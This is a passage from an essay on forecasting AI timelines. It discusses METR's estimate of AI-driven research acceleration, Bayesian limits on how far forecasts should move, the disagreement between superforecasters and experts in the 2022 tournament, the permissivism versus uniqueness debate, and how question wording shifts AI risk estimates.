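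The result depends heavily on the current speed. Kokotajlo's lower bound was 1.04, from an experiment that METR ran and thought was biased downward. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives spring 2030. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in a survey, which gives September 2027.

The full model, in which the doublings get faster, gave an earlier date than the simple calculation. Kokotajlo's final median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, and Lifland's was January 2030. They differed much more about slow scenarios. Kokotajlo was 90% confident that the Automated Coder would arrive by April 2030, and Lifland was 90% confident that it would arrive by October 2070.

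Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on time horizons, engineers' speed and AI companies' revenue, gave him nearly the same date. But he chose the inputs to all three. The AI Futures Project admits that its members may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs. The same bias may therefore have affected all three methods, in which case their agreement adds little evidence beyond what one method provides.

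### A speed-up the model had nearly excluded

The largest revision came in November 2026, after METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

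Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Kokotajlo was the most bullish of them, but less than three months earlier his version of their model had given a probability under 4% to a speed-up that large by November. All of them now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they put the probability of AGI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. In August Kokotajlo had given only a 50% probability to a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving before 2029.

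In one of their methods, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI already sped up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in those simulations was February 2027. Bayes' rule supports this filtering if the model is right, but the model gave that speedup a chance below 4%, so seeing it is also evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose someone is 90% confident in a model that gives a result a 4% chance, and thinks the result had a 40% chance if the model is wrong. After seeing the result, they should be only about 47% confident in the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for the flaw but reached no firm conclusion. They also compared the filtered model with simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

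The speed-up may also be smaller than it seems. Lorica notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Readers can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the explanation, but not faster growth in computing power for experiments. In one published model, doubling experimental computing power relative to its trend would make progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. A company has good reason to give its researchers more computing power when they become more productive,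 so Tadepalli expects that this happened.

Tadepalli also tested the staff's reports of their own productivity. If AI made each researcher 7 times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to use the latest AI instead of an older model. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to working about 1.3 times faster. The comparison isn't exact, since the OpenAI researchers would still have had the older model, but it illustrates the prior predictive check, because people who accept a large multiple in the abstract may reject what it implies about firing their colleagues.

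Other observers responded to the same news more cautiously than the AI Futures Project did. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

### Whether frequent revision is a fault

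Within two years, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from 2027 to the end of 2030 and most of the way back. Bayesian reasoning gives a more precise test of changes like these than critics do when they treat them as proof that the original numbers meant nothing.

A coherent person's credence today must equal the average of the credences they might hold next month, weighted by how likely each one is. If Kokotajlo were sure that he would believe something more strongly next month, he would already have a reason to believe it more strongly now. Someone at 1% can't think they have more than a 2% chance of being at 50% next month, because a larger chance would make the average higher than 1%.

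This rule concerns the average change, so the most likely change can still be predictable. Someone who gives the event a 1% probability will probably lower it toward zero, with a small chance of raising it sharply.

The rule also doesn't apply to median dates. Suppose a person gives AGI a 6.7% chance of arriving each year, so their median is ten years away. If a year passes without AGI, the median is still ten years away, which is a year later than the original date. The person could have predicted this shift with 93% confidence. Their credence that AGI will arrive by the original date has fallen from 50% to about 46%, but the 6.7% chance that it would have risen to 100% exactly balances this fall. So a median that keeps moving later, or sometimes jumps earlier, isn't a sign of irrationality.

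The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin found in 2021 how much movement a rational person should expect. They measure movement by squaring each change in a credence and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the credence, which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Their result is that

expected movement = expected reduction in uncertainty

Suppose a credence is p now and will be q after the next piece of news. The average of q is p, so the expected value of (q − p)² is the average of q² minus p². The expected fall in uncertainty, p − p² minus the average of q − q², has the same value. Because the two are equal for each piece of news, their totals are equal over any series of news.

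When the answer finally becomes known, no uncertainty is left. The total movement a person should expect is therefore the uncertainty they started with:

| Starting credence | Total expected movement |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 |

A change of ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the total of squared changes. Someone who starts at 50% can make 25 changes of that size before exceeding the expected total, while someone who starts at 1% reaches it with one. We should therefore expect frequent large revisions from people with middling credences and find them much more suspicious in people with very low ones.

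The expected amount is an average, and individual histories vary a lot around it. Suppose a person whose credence is 1% gets no new information until the question is settled. Their credence then has a 99% chance of falling to zero, a movement of 0.0001, and a 1% chance of jumping to 100%, a movement of 0.98. The average movement is 0.0099.

Suppose someone with a history like Kokotajlo's gave 50% to AGI by the end of 2027, fell to 15% when progress seemed slow, and returned to 50% after new evidence. The squares of the two changes add up to 0.245, nearly all the movement they should have expected at the start. With the question still open, they should expect another 0.25, which would bring the total to about twice what they originally expected. But a rational person starting at 50% can have up to an 18% chance of making this round trip, since the chance of falling to 15% is at most 59% and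 the chance of then climbing back to 50% is at most 30%. The round trip is therefore far from proof of irrationality.

Excess movement is convincing evidence only when it appears across many questions and many people. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that the field has no stock of settled forecasts for checking anyone's calibration. The group's published medians also aren't credences in a single fixed claim, and the decision in August 2026 to assume no slowdown changed the question.

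The reasons for some revisions are more worrying than their number. Lifland moved the median forecast for AGI earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031. Lifland has forgotten the reasons for two of these moves, and thinks one came partly from spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. Colleagues' opinions can be evidence, but their agreement is weak evidence if they are a selected group. Lifland had earlier discounted the views of people in AI safety for this reason.

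Other revisions come from thinking longer about the same facts. A commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) first placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then worked through the numbers, found that their views were close to Lifland's, and said they "aren't that stable". Augenblick and Rabin's result assumes a person who has already drawn every conclusion from what they know, which no real forecaster has. Such a revision shows that the earlier number was poorly thought out, though it may still have been reasonable for someone who had not had time to think further.

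### Updates that people could have made earlier

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the rule about expected movement to worries about AI in a 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*. People often accept an argument that AI will become powerful and dangerous but feel little alarm until they see an impressive system. If they can already predict that such systems will come and will make the danger feel more real, they should be somewhat more worried now. Carlsmith suggests vividly imagining the future evidence and asking how worried one would be after seeing it.

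Carlsmith's argument counts against a low probability only if the person thinks the evidence is likely enough to appear. Suppose someone gives the event a 1% chance, but also thinks there is a 10% chance of seeing AI run most of a company's research by 2028, and would move to 50% if they saw it. Those views are inconsistent, because the last two imply a probability of at least 5%. If the person instead gives that evidence a 1% chance, they can coherently stay near 1%, but they should be surprised if it appears.

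Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about November 2026. AI companies had been reporting rapid internal progress for months, and people who changed their minds only when METR confirmed it "should have made a lot of these updates months ago". That is a fair criticism of anyone who believed the companies. Someone who distrusted them had a good reason to wait for outside researchers, even if a company had redacted some of the researchers' evidence.

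Anyone who raises their forecast after reports of acceleration should also lower it after reports that point the other way. Tadepalli, who calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric", thinks Google DeepMind's return to the front rank, apparently without better internal models, is evidence against the idea that AI assistance now determines which company leads.

### What trends can prove

Moving from 1% to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99. Suppose one striking report raised someone's probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 from 25% to 60%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 4.5. The same report would raise a probability of 1% to about 4%, and three independent reports of equal strength would raise it to 48%.

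Reports about AI progress are rarely independent, and the chance that a report is misleading limits its likelihood ratio. If there is a 10% chance that METR would have reported the same acceleration even with no Superhuman AI Researcher near, perhaps because of extra computing power, the ratio can't exceed 10. Further reports based on the same benchmarks or staff surveys would be open to the same doubt. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

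A trend can also make an event more likely by one date but less likely by an earlier one. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) found some reason to raise the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by 2033, because the trend in time horizons had held up. It lowered the chance of this happening before 2028, because progress had not been unusually fast.

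Trends count most against people who expected progress to stop. Cotra predicted in January 2026 that the best 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, and by early March a model had reached about 12 hours. At four months per doubling, it would reach almost 70 hours by December, well above her 80th percentile of 40 hours. Someone who had forecast a plateau would have been much further off than Cotra and should have revised their forecast substantially.

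But many people who give 1% to transformative AI within ten years don't expect a plateau in coding. Suppose a sceptic gives 20% to an Automated Coder within the decade and, if it arrives, 5% to the economy being transformed before the decade ends, which together give 1%. If progress in coding convinced the sceptic that the Automated Coder was certain to arrive, their credence in transformative AI would rise only to 5%. Even a dramatic trend in coding would therefore have a likelihood ratio of only about 5. A second sceptic, who gives just over 1% to the Automated Coder but 90% to transformation if it arrives, would go from 1% to 90% on the same evidence.

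Evidence about other kinds of work is more useful to a sceptic who doubts that results in coding extend to the whole economy. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, though two lead its index of benchmark results. It is therefore reasonable for now to doubt how far benchmark trends carry over to ordinary jobs. That doubt would become much less reasonable if models began to meet such standards in one occupation after another.

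## Superforecasters and experts who disagree

People who can't judge the trends in AI for themselves may want to rely on experts, who know the subject, or superforecasters, who have been right about other subjects. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought the two groups together for several months, and they still gave very different probabilities at the end.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, mostly on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They answered questions ranging from AI test scores in 2024 to human extinction by 2100, first alone and then in teams, where they explained their forecasts in writing and tried to persuade one another. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and gave prizes for well-reasoned explanations.

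Forecasts made in 2022 about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the forecasters, and a correct forecast of extinction could never be rewarded. For the distant questions, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast. The idea is that if the others are trying to be accurate, a participant can best predict their answers by estimating the truth. But a participant who knows that the other group is worried can predict its answer correctly without sharing the worry.

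According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave a 1% chance to AGI by 2030 and experts gave 9%. The forecast was about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. For human extinction caused by AI by 2100, the median superforecaster gave 0.38% and the median AI expert gave 3%. On both questions, the experts' odds were eight to ten times the superforecasters' odds. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would be enough to close either gap, while moving from 1% to 50% takes a ratio of 99.

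Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion hardly changed the views of superforecasters or experts, although both groups had incentives to share their best arguments.

The two groups disagreed about more than when advanced AI would arrive. When the organisers asked superforecasters to suppose that AGI or transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% (in a separate survey from the one that gave 0.38%) to 1%. That is only a third of the AI experts' estimate without that assumption. A superforecaster who held both the 0.225% and 1% estimates could give at most a 22.5% chance to such AI arriving by 2070, because 22.5% of 1% accounts for the whole 0.225%.

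Some of the disagreement probably had little to do with evidence. About 42% of the experts had attended meetups of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Participants also remembered some colleagues who made little effort and some who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is incoherent.

In a follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute chose 22 people who disagreed even more. The worried participants, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Such questions are hard to find for the sceptics, because their probabilities must be coherent. If an event would raise a sceptic's credence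 from 0.12% to 5%, the sceptic can give that event at most a 2.4% chance.

### One reasonable answer or several

By the end of the tournament the two groups had heard each other's arguments and could consult the same material. If uniqueness is true, at least one group had misjudged that material. Permissivists can say that 1% and 9% were both reasonable.

The best-known arguments for uniqueness come from Roger White. In *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005), he considers a juror who thinks the evidence permits either believing that the defendant is guilty or believing that the defendant is innocent. The juror could study the evidence, or could take a pill that produces one of the two beliefs at random. Either way the juror ends up with a permitted belief, so studying the evidence seems to add nothing. The juror could also adopt whichever belief was more convenient without being irrational. Since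 a pill is obviously a bad way to reach a verdict, White concludes that the evidence never permits both beliefs.

If the same evidence permits different beliefs, choosing one of them can seem arbitrary. This objection is most convincing when the permitted beliefs contradict each other, but forecasters who put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 1% and 9% both expect it not to arrive by then. Still, a forecaster who accepts that both numbers are permitted has to explain why anyone should listen to theirs.

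Thomas Kelly answered White in *Evidence Can Be Permissive* (2013). He drew on William James's point that our two goals of believing what is true and avoiding error can conflict. People who care more about avoiding error will wait for more evidence before believing something, and no rule fixes how much anyone should care about it. Kelly also thought uniqueness implausible for precise credences. If two people are fairly confident that a party will win an election and one is very slightly more confident, it seems excessive to insist that one of them is irrational.

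That example suggests that 1% and 1.1% can both be reasonable, and perhaps 1% and 2%, but it doesn't obviously support the same conclusion about 1% and 50%. James's two goals could justify a wider gap. As Pettigrew's argument about the safest guess suggests, people who differ in how much they mind being badly wrong might start from very different priors. By 2022, however, the participants had decades of AI research to go on, so they were well past that starting point.

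Miriam Schoenfield's *Permission to Believe* (2014) replies more directly to the pill example. On this view, people can rationally use different epistemic standards, meaning rules for getting from evidence to belief. People think that following their own standards tends to lead to the truth. The pill might produce a belief that conflicts with those standards, so they would consider it a worse method than studying the evidence. Schoenfield applies the same idea to people who discover that they hold a belief because of where they grew up or studied. The discovery should worry them if it suggests they reasoned badly, but they can keep the belief if it suggests only that they acquired one reasonable set of standards rather than another.

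I think Schoenfield's reply would work for a committed superforecaster, who can trust the habit of starting from base rates, and for an expert who trusts detailed knowledge of the technology. It doesn't help an outsider who has no settled standards and wants to know which group to believe.

### Learning that a peer disagrees

David Christensen gave a standard example of peer disagreement in 2007. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Both should become much less confident, because the other person is no more likely to have made the mistake. Philosophers who extend this to other subjects, often called conciliationists, think people should move a long way toward the view of an equally informed and able person who disagrees with them.

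When two friends calculate their shares of a restaurant bill and get different answers, at least one of them has made a mistake. If uniqueness is true, a body of evidence also supports exactly one credence, so when two forecasters who are peers disagree, at least one of them has made a mistake. If permissivism is true, the disagreement may not involve a mistake. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), Kelly objected that splitting the difference ignores how well each person reasoned. Someone who judged the evidence correctly has better grounds for keeping their credence than someone who misjudged it, even if each looks to the other like a peer.

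Kelly's point is right but hard to apply, because both groups in the tournament thought they had judged the evidence correctly and neither had a way to check.

Permissivism doesn't justify ignoring a peer either. Two credences can both be reasonable even if one is closer to the truth, and a peer's opinions are evidence if they tend to track the truth. Suppose a superforecaster puts the probability of AGI by 2030 at 1%, the experts put it at 9%, and the superforecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the experts see the question more clearly. Giving the experts' forecast a 20% weight produces an average of 2.6%, and a 50% weight produces 5%. To stay at 1%, the superforecaster has to be almost sure that the experts don't see the question more clearly.

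In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the economist Robert Aumann proved that if two people share a prior and update by Bayes' rule, and each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, their credences must be equal, even if they have seen different evidence. The superforecasters and experts knew roughly what the other group thought and still disagreed, so they either had different priors or were not reasoning as the theorem requires. A defender of uniqueness will say that somebody was irrational, and a permissivist will say that the priors differed, so the disagreement doesn't settle which of these views is right.

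Different priors explain why the two groups' forecasts didn't converge, but a new argument with a likelihood ratio of 3 should still have tripled everyone's odds. If nobody's forecast changed much, the participants had either heard most of the arguments before or discounted the ones they disliked.

### A broad distribution

Toby Ord draws a different lesson from lasting disagreement. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he argues that most people should spread their credence over a wide range of dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines. Anyone with a narrow range must think that peers who disagree are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly, although between peers that happens about half the time.

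Ord adds that the forecasters in the dispute are more uncertain than their reputations suggest. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but he gave a 10% chance to a date after 2050. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He uses "transformative AI" to mean roughly AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the pace of scientific progress.

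The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, gives a rough idea of how much broader a pooled view would be than a single expert's. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the total variation comes from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. If variation means variance, a view that weights every panel member equally would have about twice the variance of a typical member's, and so a standard deviation about 1.4 times as large.

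A broad distribution is much harder to reconcile with a 1% chance of transformative AI within ten years than with a 50% chance. Ord's figures imply a chance of a little over 40%. His earliest plausible wait, 3 years, is a quarter of his median wait of 12 years. If a sceptic gives 1% but is equally uncertain in proportion, with waiting times that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the sceptic's median wait is over 120 years. Some people do expect transformative AI to take that long, but uncertainty alone doesn't justify the 1%.

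Ord's argument depends on who counts as a peer. Someone who thinks most short-timeline forecasters belong to one social circle can reasonably count them as a few voices instead of many, and someone who thinks superforecasters know too little about AI can reasonably discount them. These judgements would be easier to make if one group's forecasts had turned out better than the other's.

### The 2025 scoring

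By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored them. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

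Individual participants, however, failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, so anyone who expected little change would tend to score well. Such questions are a poor test of how well people foresee a break with the past.

On these questions, taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy over individuals by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. This is the tournament's best practical argument for conciliation, and it holds whether or not uniqueness is true. Taking the median helps when people's errors point in different directions and cancel out, which they did not do on AI.

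Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four outcomes that occurred. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio |
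|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| All four, if independent | 0.003% | 0.2% | 65 |

If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply the ratios. Someone who began with equal trust in the two groups' views of AI progress would then be 98% confident in the experts' view.

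The four results were not independent. The same improvement in language models raised all of them, and anyone who had learned in 2022 that the MATH score would be so high would have raised their olympiad forecast too. In the extreme case, an olympiad gold never happens without the other three results. The probability of all four is then the probability of the gold, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The ratio is 3.7, which would raise trust in the experts from 50% to only 79%. The real ratio lies somewhere between 3.7 and 65, and narrowing it down would require knowing how the participants thought the outcomes were linked.

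The four questions also came from a larger set, and they stand out because their outcomes surprised people. Picking out surprises favours whoever gives higher probabilities in general. Suppose one forecaster gives 1% to each of 27 unlikely events and another gives 9%. If exactly one happens, their overall records are about equal, because the second forecaster's gain on that event balances the small losses on the other 26. Looking only at the event that happened would give a ratio of 9 to 1 in favour of the second. The superforecasters did better on some of the climate questions. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. A proper comparison of views about AI could leave out hydrogen, but it would use every AI question in the set.

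Even with the full factor of 65, the experts would not be good forecasters of AI, because someone who had given 60% to each of the four outcomes would have beaten them by another factor of 65. Choosing between the two groups can therefore be misleading. Equal trust in both gives 5% for AGI by 2030 on Bostrom's word, and near-total trust in the experts gives about 9%, but the record suggests both numbers may be too low.

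### Short-range skill and long-range views

Accuracy on near-term questions did not show whose long-term views to trust, as the organisers had hoped it would. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of existential risk by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. A weak link would have been hard to detect, though, because accuracy varied so little between participants and many of the questions were not about AI.

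Epoch AI found a similar result in a survey in which 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter, predicted what would happen in AI during 2025. Their median forecasts for test scores were good. They expected a best score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the actual best was 40.7%. But they expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be $16 billion, about half of the actual $30.4 billion. Respondents who expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected this later. The comparison was narrow, because 90% of respondents expected such machines by 2040 and hardly anyone would have given them a 1% chance within ten years.

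People can agree about AI systems' test scores but disagree about what they mean. Some sceptics, for example, expect rapid progress in coding but little change in the economy. Accurate forecasts of test scores are therefore weak evidence for or against anyone's forecast of transformative AI.

Scott Alexander raises the same problem for AI forecasters in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026). He says that they now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, and that researchers need to learn how far this success carries over to other kinds of question. AI forecasters could at least answer thousands of questions on subjects where outcomes come quickly, which would show whether those that are accurate in one subject are also accurate in another.

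### What the groups think now

Superforecasters have changed their minds a great deal since 2022, when they were nine times less likely than experts to expect AGI by 2030. In the eighth wave of LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026, the median superforecaster and the median expert both gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, their median years were 2047 and 2050, respectively. The size of the change is uncertain because LEAP's panel is not the same set of people as the tournament's, and its question depends on the panel's judgment rather than Bostrom's.

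The panel also rates how important AI will be by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between them halved in nine months, after four months of argument in the tournament had barely changed it. The superforecasters' earlier views fitted the news less well, so it was reasonable for them to revise more.

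The panel has still underestimated the speed of AI progress. Todd, who joined it in August 2025, forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most members' forecasts. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it was 94% by September 2026. Most members expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in the spring. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

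AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them. LEAP's experts had been closer, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, such a problem by 2040. But they disagreed widely. Sarma and colleagues note that a quarter of them gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less.

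Todd thinks the forecasters were right about some things. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there has been none.

### How the wording changes the answer

AI researchers' forecasts can depend on how a question is framed, apart from any disagreement between the researchers themselves. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The survey asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when it would be possible to automate every occupation fully, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

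An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet researchers from the same population gave dates 69 years apart for these two nearly identical events. By comparison, the 50% date for the question about tasks moved 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which many people treated as major news. Each respondent saw only one of the two questions, so none contradicted themselves, but many would presumably have answered the other one differently.

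The effect can be even larger for small probabilities. When researchers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for odds and offered examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million. Tournament participants may have had a milder version of this problem. Their background reading listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%.

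Estimates also depend on who answers. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median in the 40–60% range for a Harvard audience that answered a similar question before hearing any speakers. People who attend an evening event about AI risk are not typical, and to a lesser degree neither are researchers who choose to fill in a long survey about it.

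Even careful survey organisers can misread their own results. The Forecasting Research Institute once asked members of its LEAP panel to predict what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had best matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first described as the chance of the scenario. But a forecaster who was certain that progress would be moderate could answer 23% because they expected that share of the panel to call it rapid anyway. Another could give the same answer because they saw a 23% chance of progress that everyone would call rapid. The critic titotal pointed this out, and the institute has since corrected the wording in *Introducing LEAP*.

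LEAP's experts gave on average a 35% chance that AI would rank with agriculture or higher by 2040, while their median answers implied about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Agriculture was at least as large a change as the industrial revolution, so the first figure is close to a forecast of transformative AI. Comparing an average with a median may explain some of the gap. Beyond that, either many experts think AI can transform the world without meeting the panel's demanding test for AGI, or the two questions led them to think about AI differently.

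More recent surveys have asked different questions. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers, who were divided on whether AI would soon start to improve itself and how dangerous that would be. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Researchers who put the probability at 1% and researchers who put it at 50% could both hold that view, so the result doesn't show what probability they would give.

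### Limits on permissivism

Few permissivists think that every coherent credence is reasonable, but a limit is hard to justify. Sophie Horowitz argued in *Immoderately Rational* (2014) that moderate permissivism has trouble explaining why anyone should want to be rational. Defenders of uniqueness can say that the one rational credence is our best guide to the truth, and those who permit every coherent credence can say that each person expects their own to be the most accurate. Moderate permissivists can't easily give either explanation.

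Suppose a rule permits any probability from 1% to 40% for transformative AI within ten years and forbids 50%. Under squared error, a person whose credence is p expects a different credence q to score worse than their own by (p − q)². Someone at 40% therefore expects the forbidden 50% to be worse by 0.01 and the permitted 1% to be worse by about 0.15. Since they expect 50% to be much more accurate than 1%, accuracy can't be their reason for respecting the rule.

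A moderate permissivist can answer that facts everyone accepts set the limit, because a credence beyond it conflicts with those facts whatever standards a person holds. The uniform prior on climate sensitivity failed this way. The answer is good when such facts exist, but it gives a sharp boundary only when they are as informative as they were about the climate.

The range of informed opinion is an unreliable test of whether a probability is unreasonable. By that test, 50% looks unreasonable if no serious forecaster goes above 20%. But anyone who in 2022 gave AI a 30% chance of winning an olympiad gold by 2025 was far above the medians of both superforecasters and experts, and did better than either group. A limit set by opinion would have counted that forecast as unreasonable.

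Both sides should accept that a probability is unreasonable if it changes greatly when the question is reworded. Someone who would give 5% to a question and one in a million to a rephrased version hasn't yet formed a credence in the claim, and has little reason to defend either number. Forecasters can test themselves by answering the same question as a percentage, as odds and as a date. The test doesn't favour high or low probabilities, and someone who answers 1% every time will pass it.

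Past forecasts can also limit which probabilities count as reasonable, though unevenly. If the superforecasters thought the four AI outcomes were independent, they gave what happened about 1 chance in 32,000, and they should abandon the view of AI that produced those numbers. If they thought the outcomes would either all happen or all fail to happen, they gave it 1 chance in 43, which is ordinary bad luck. A low forecast is also hard to discredit until the event occurs. If Bostrom has not affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists, the likelihood ratio will favour the superforecasters' 1% over the experts' 9% by a factor of only 1.09. If he has, it will favour the experts by a factor of 9.

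## Refusing to give a single number

The superforecasters and experts disagreed about the number, but each gave one. Some critics think nobody should give a single number for something like the arrival of AGI. Their objection is more fundamental than Narayanan and Kapoor's, which was mainly to governments acting on such numbers.

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern questioned the aim of giving a single estimate when he reviewed Davidson's report, though he accepted that Davidson's was probably as reasonable as any other. A single probability can't distinguish a coin that we know is fair from a coin whose bias we know nothing about, since both get 50%. Davidson averaged several versions of his model, and the average no longer shows how little confidence anyone should have in it. Halpern also suspected that the model left out factors that ten smart people would probably think of, such as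 a government hostile to AI research or a country that attacks a rival to stop it from building AGI first.

Davidson replied that he wanted to start with the simplest analysis, and that averaging does no harm to someone who maximises expected value. Comparing other ways of deciding would have meant listing the actions we could take and working out how good each would be for every arrival date. He agreed that the model probably missed some considerations, and said people should treat its results as one perspective.

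The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni raised a similar objection in an online discussion of *AI 2027*. Lifland had argued that publishing AGI forecasts is worthwhile because the subject is important and any forecast that covers the main factors needs some intuitive estimates. DiGiovanni answered that intuitions are only as reliable as whatever produces them, and that AGI forecasters get little feedback on an unusually complex subject about which well-informed people keep disagreeing. If a modeller has no reason to prefer a median of 40 to one of 50, DiGiovanni would keep the whole range from 40 to 50. He would still rule out a median of 2060, because he thought AI was progressing too fast for that to be reasonable.

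Another participant said that this was an argument against giving a median for any unprecedented event, even though forecasters have done fairly well on increasingly unusual ones. DiGiovanni replied that their record shows skill up to some degree of precision in some subjects, and that nobody knows how far that skill extends to AGI. The *AI 2027* side agreed that nobody can determine the inputs precisely, but thought the model was useful as a framework and for laying out its authors' reasoning. That is a good reason to publish the model, but it doesn't justify the particular median it produces.

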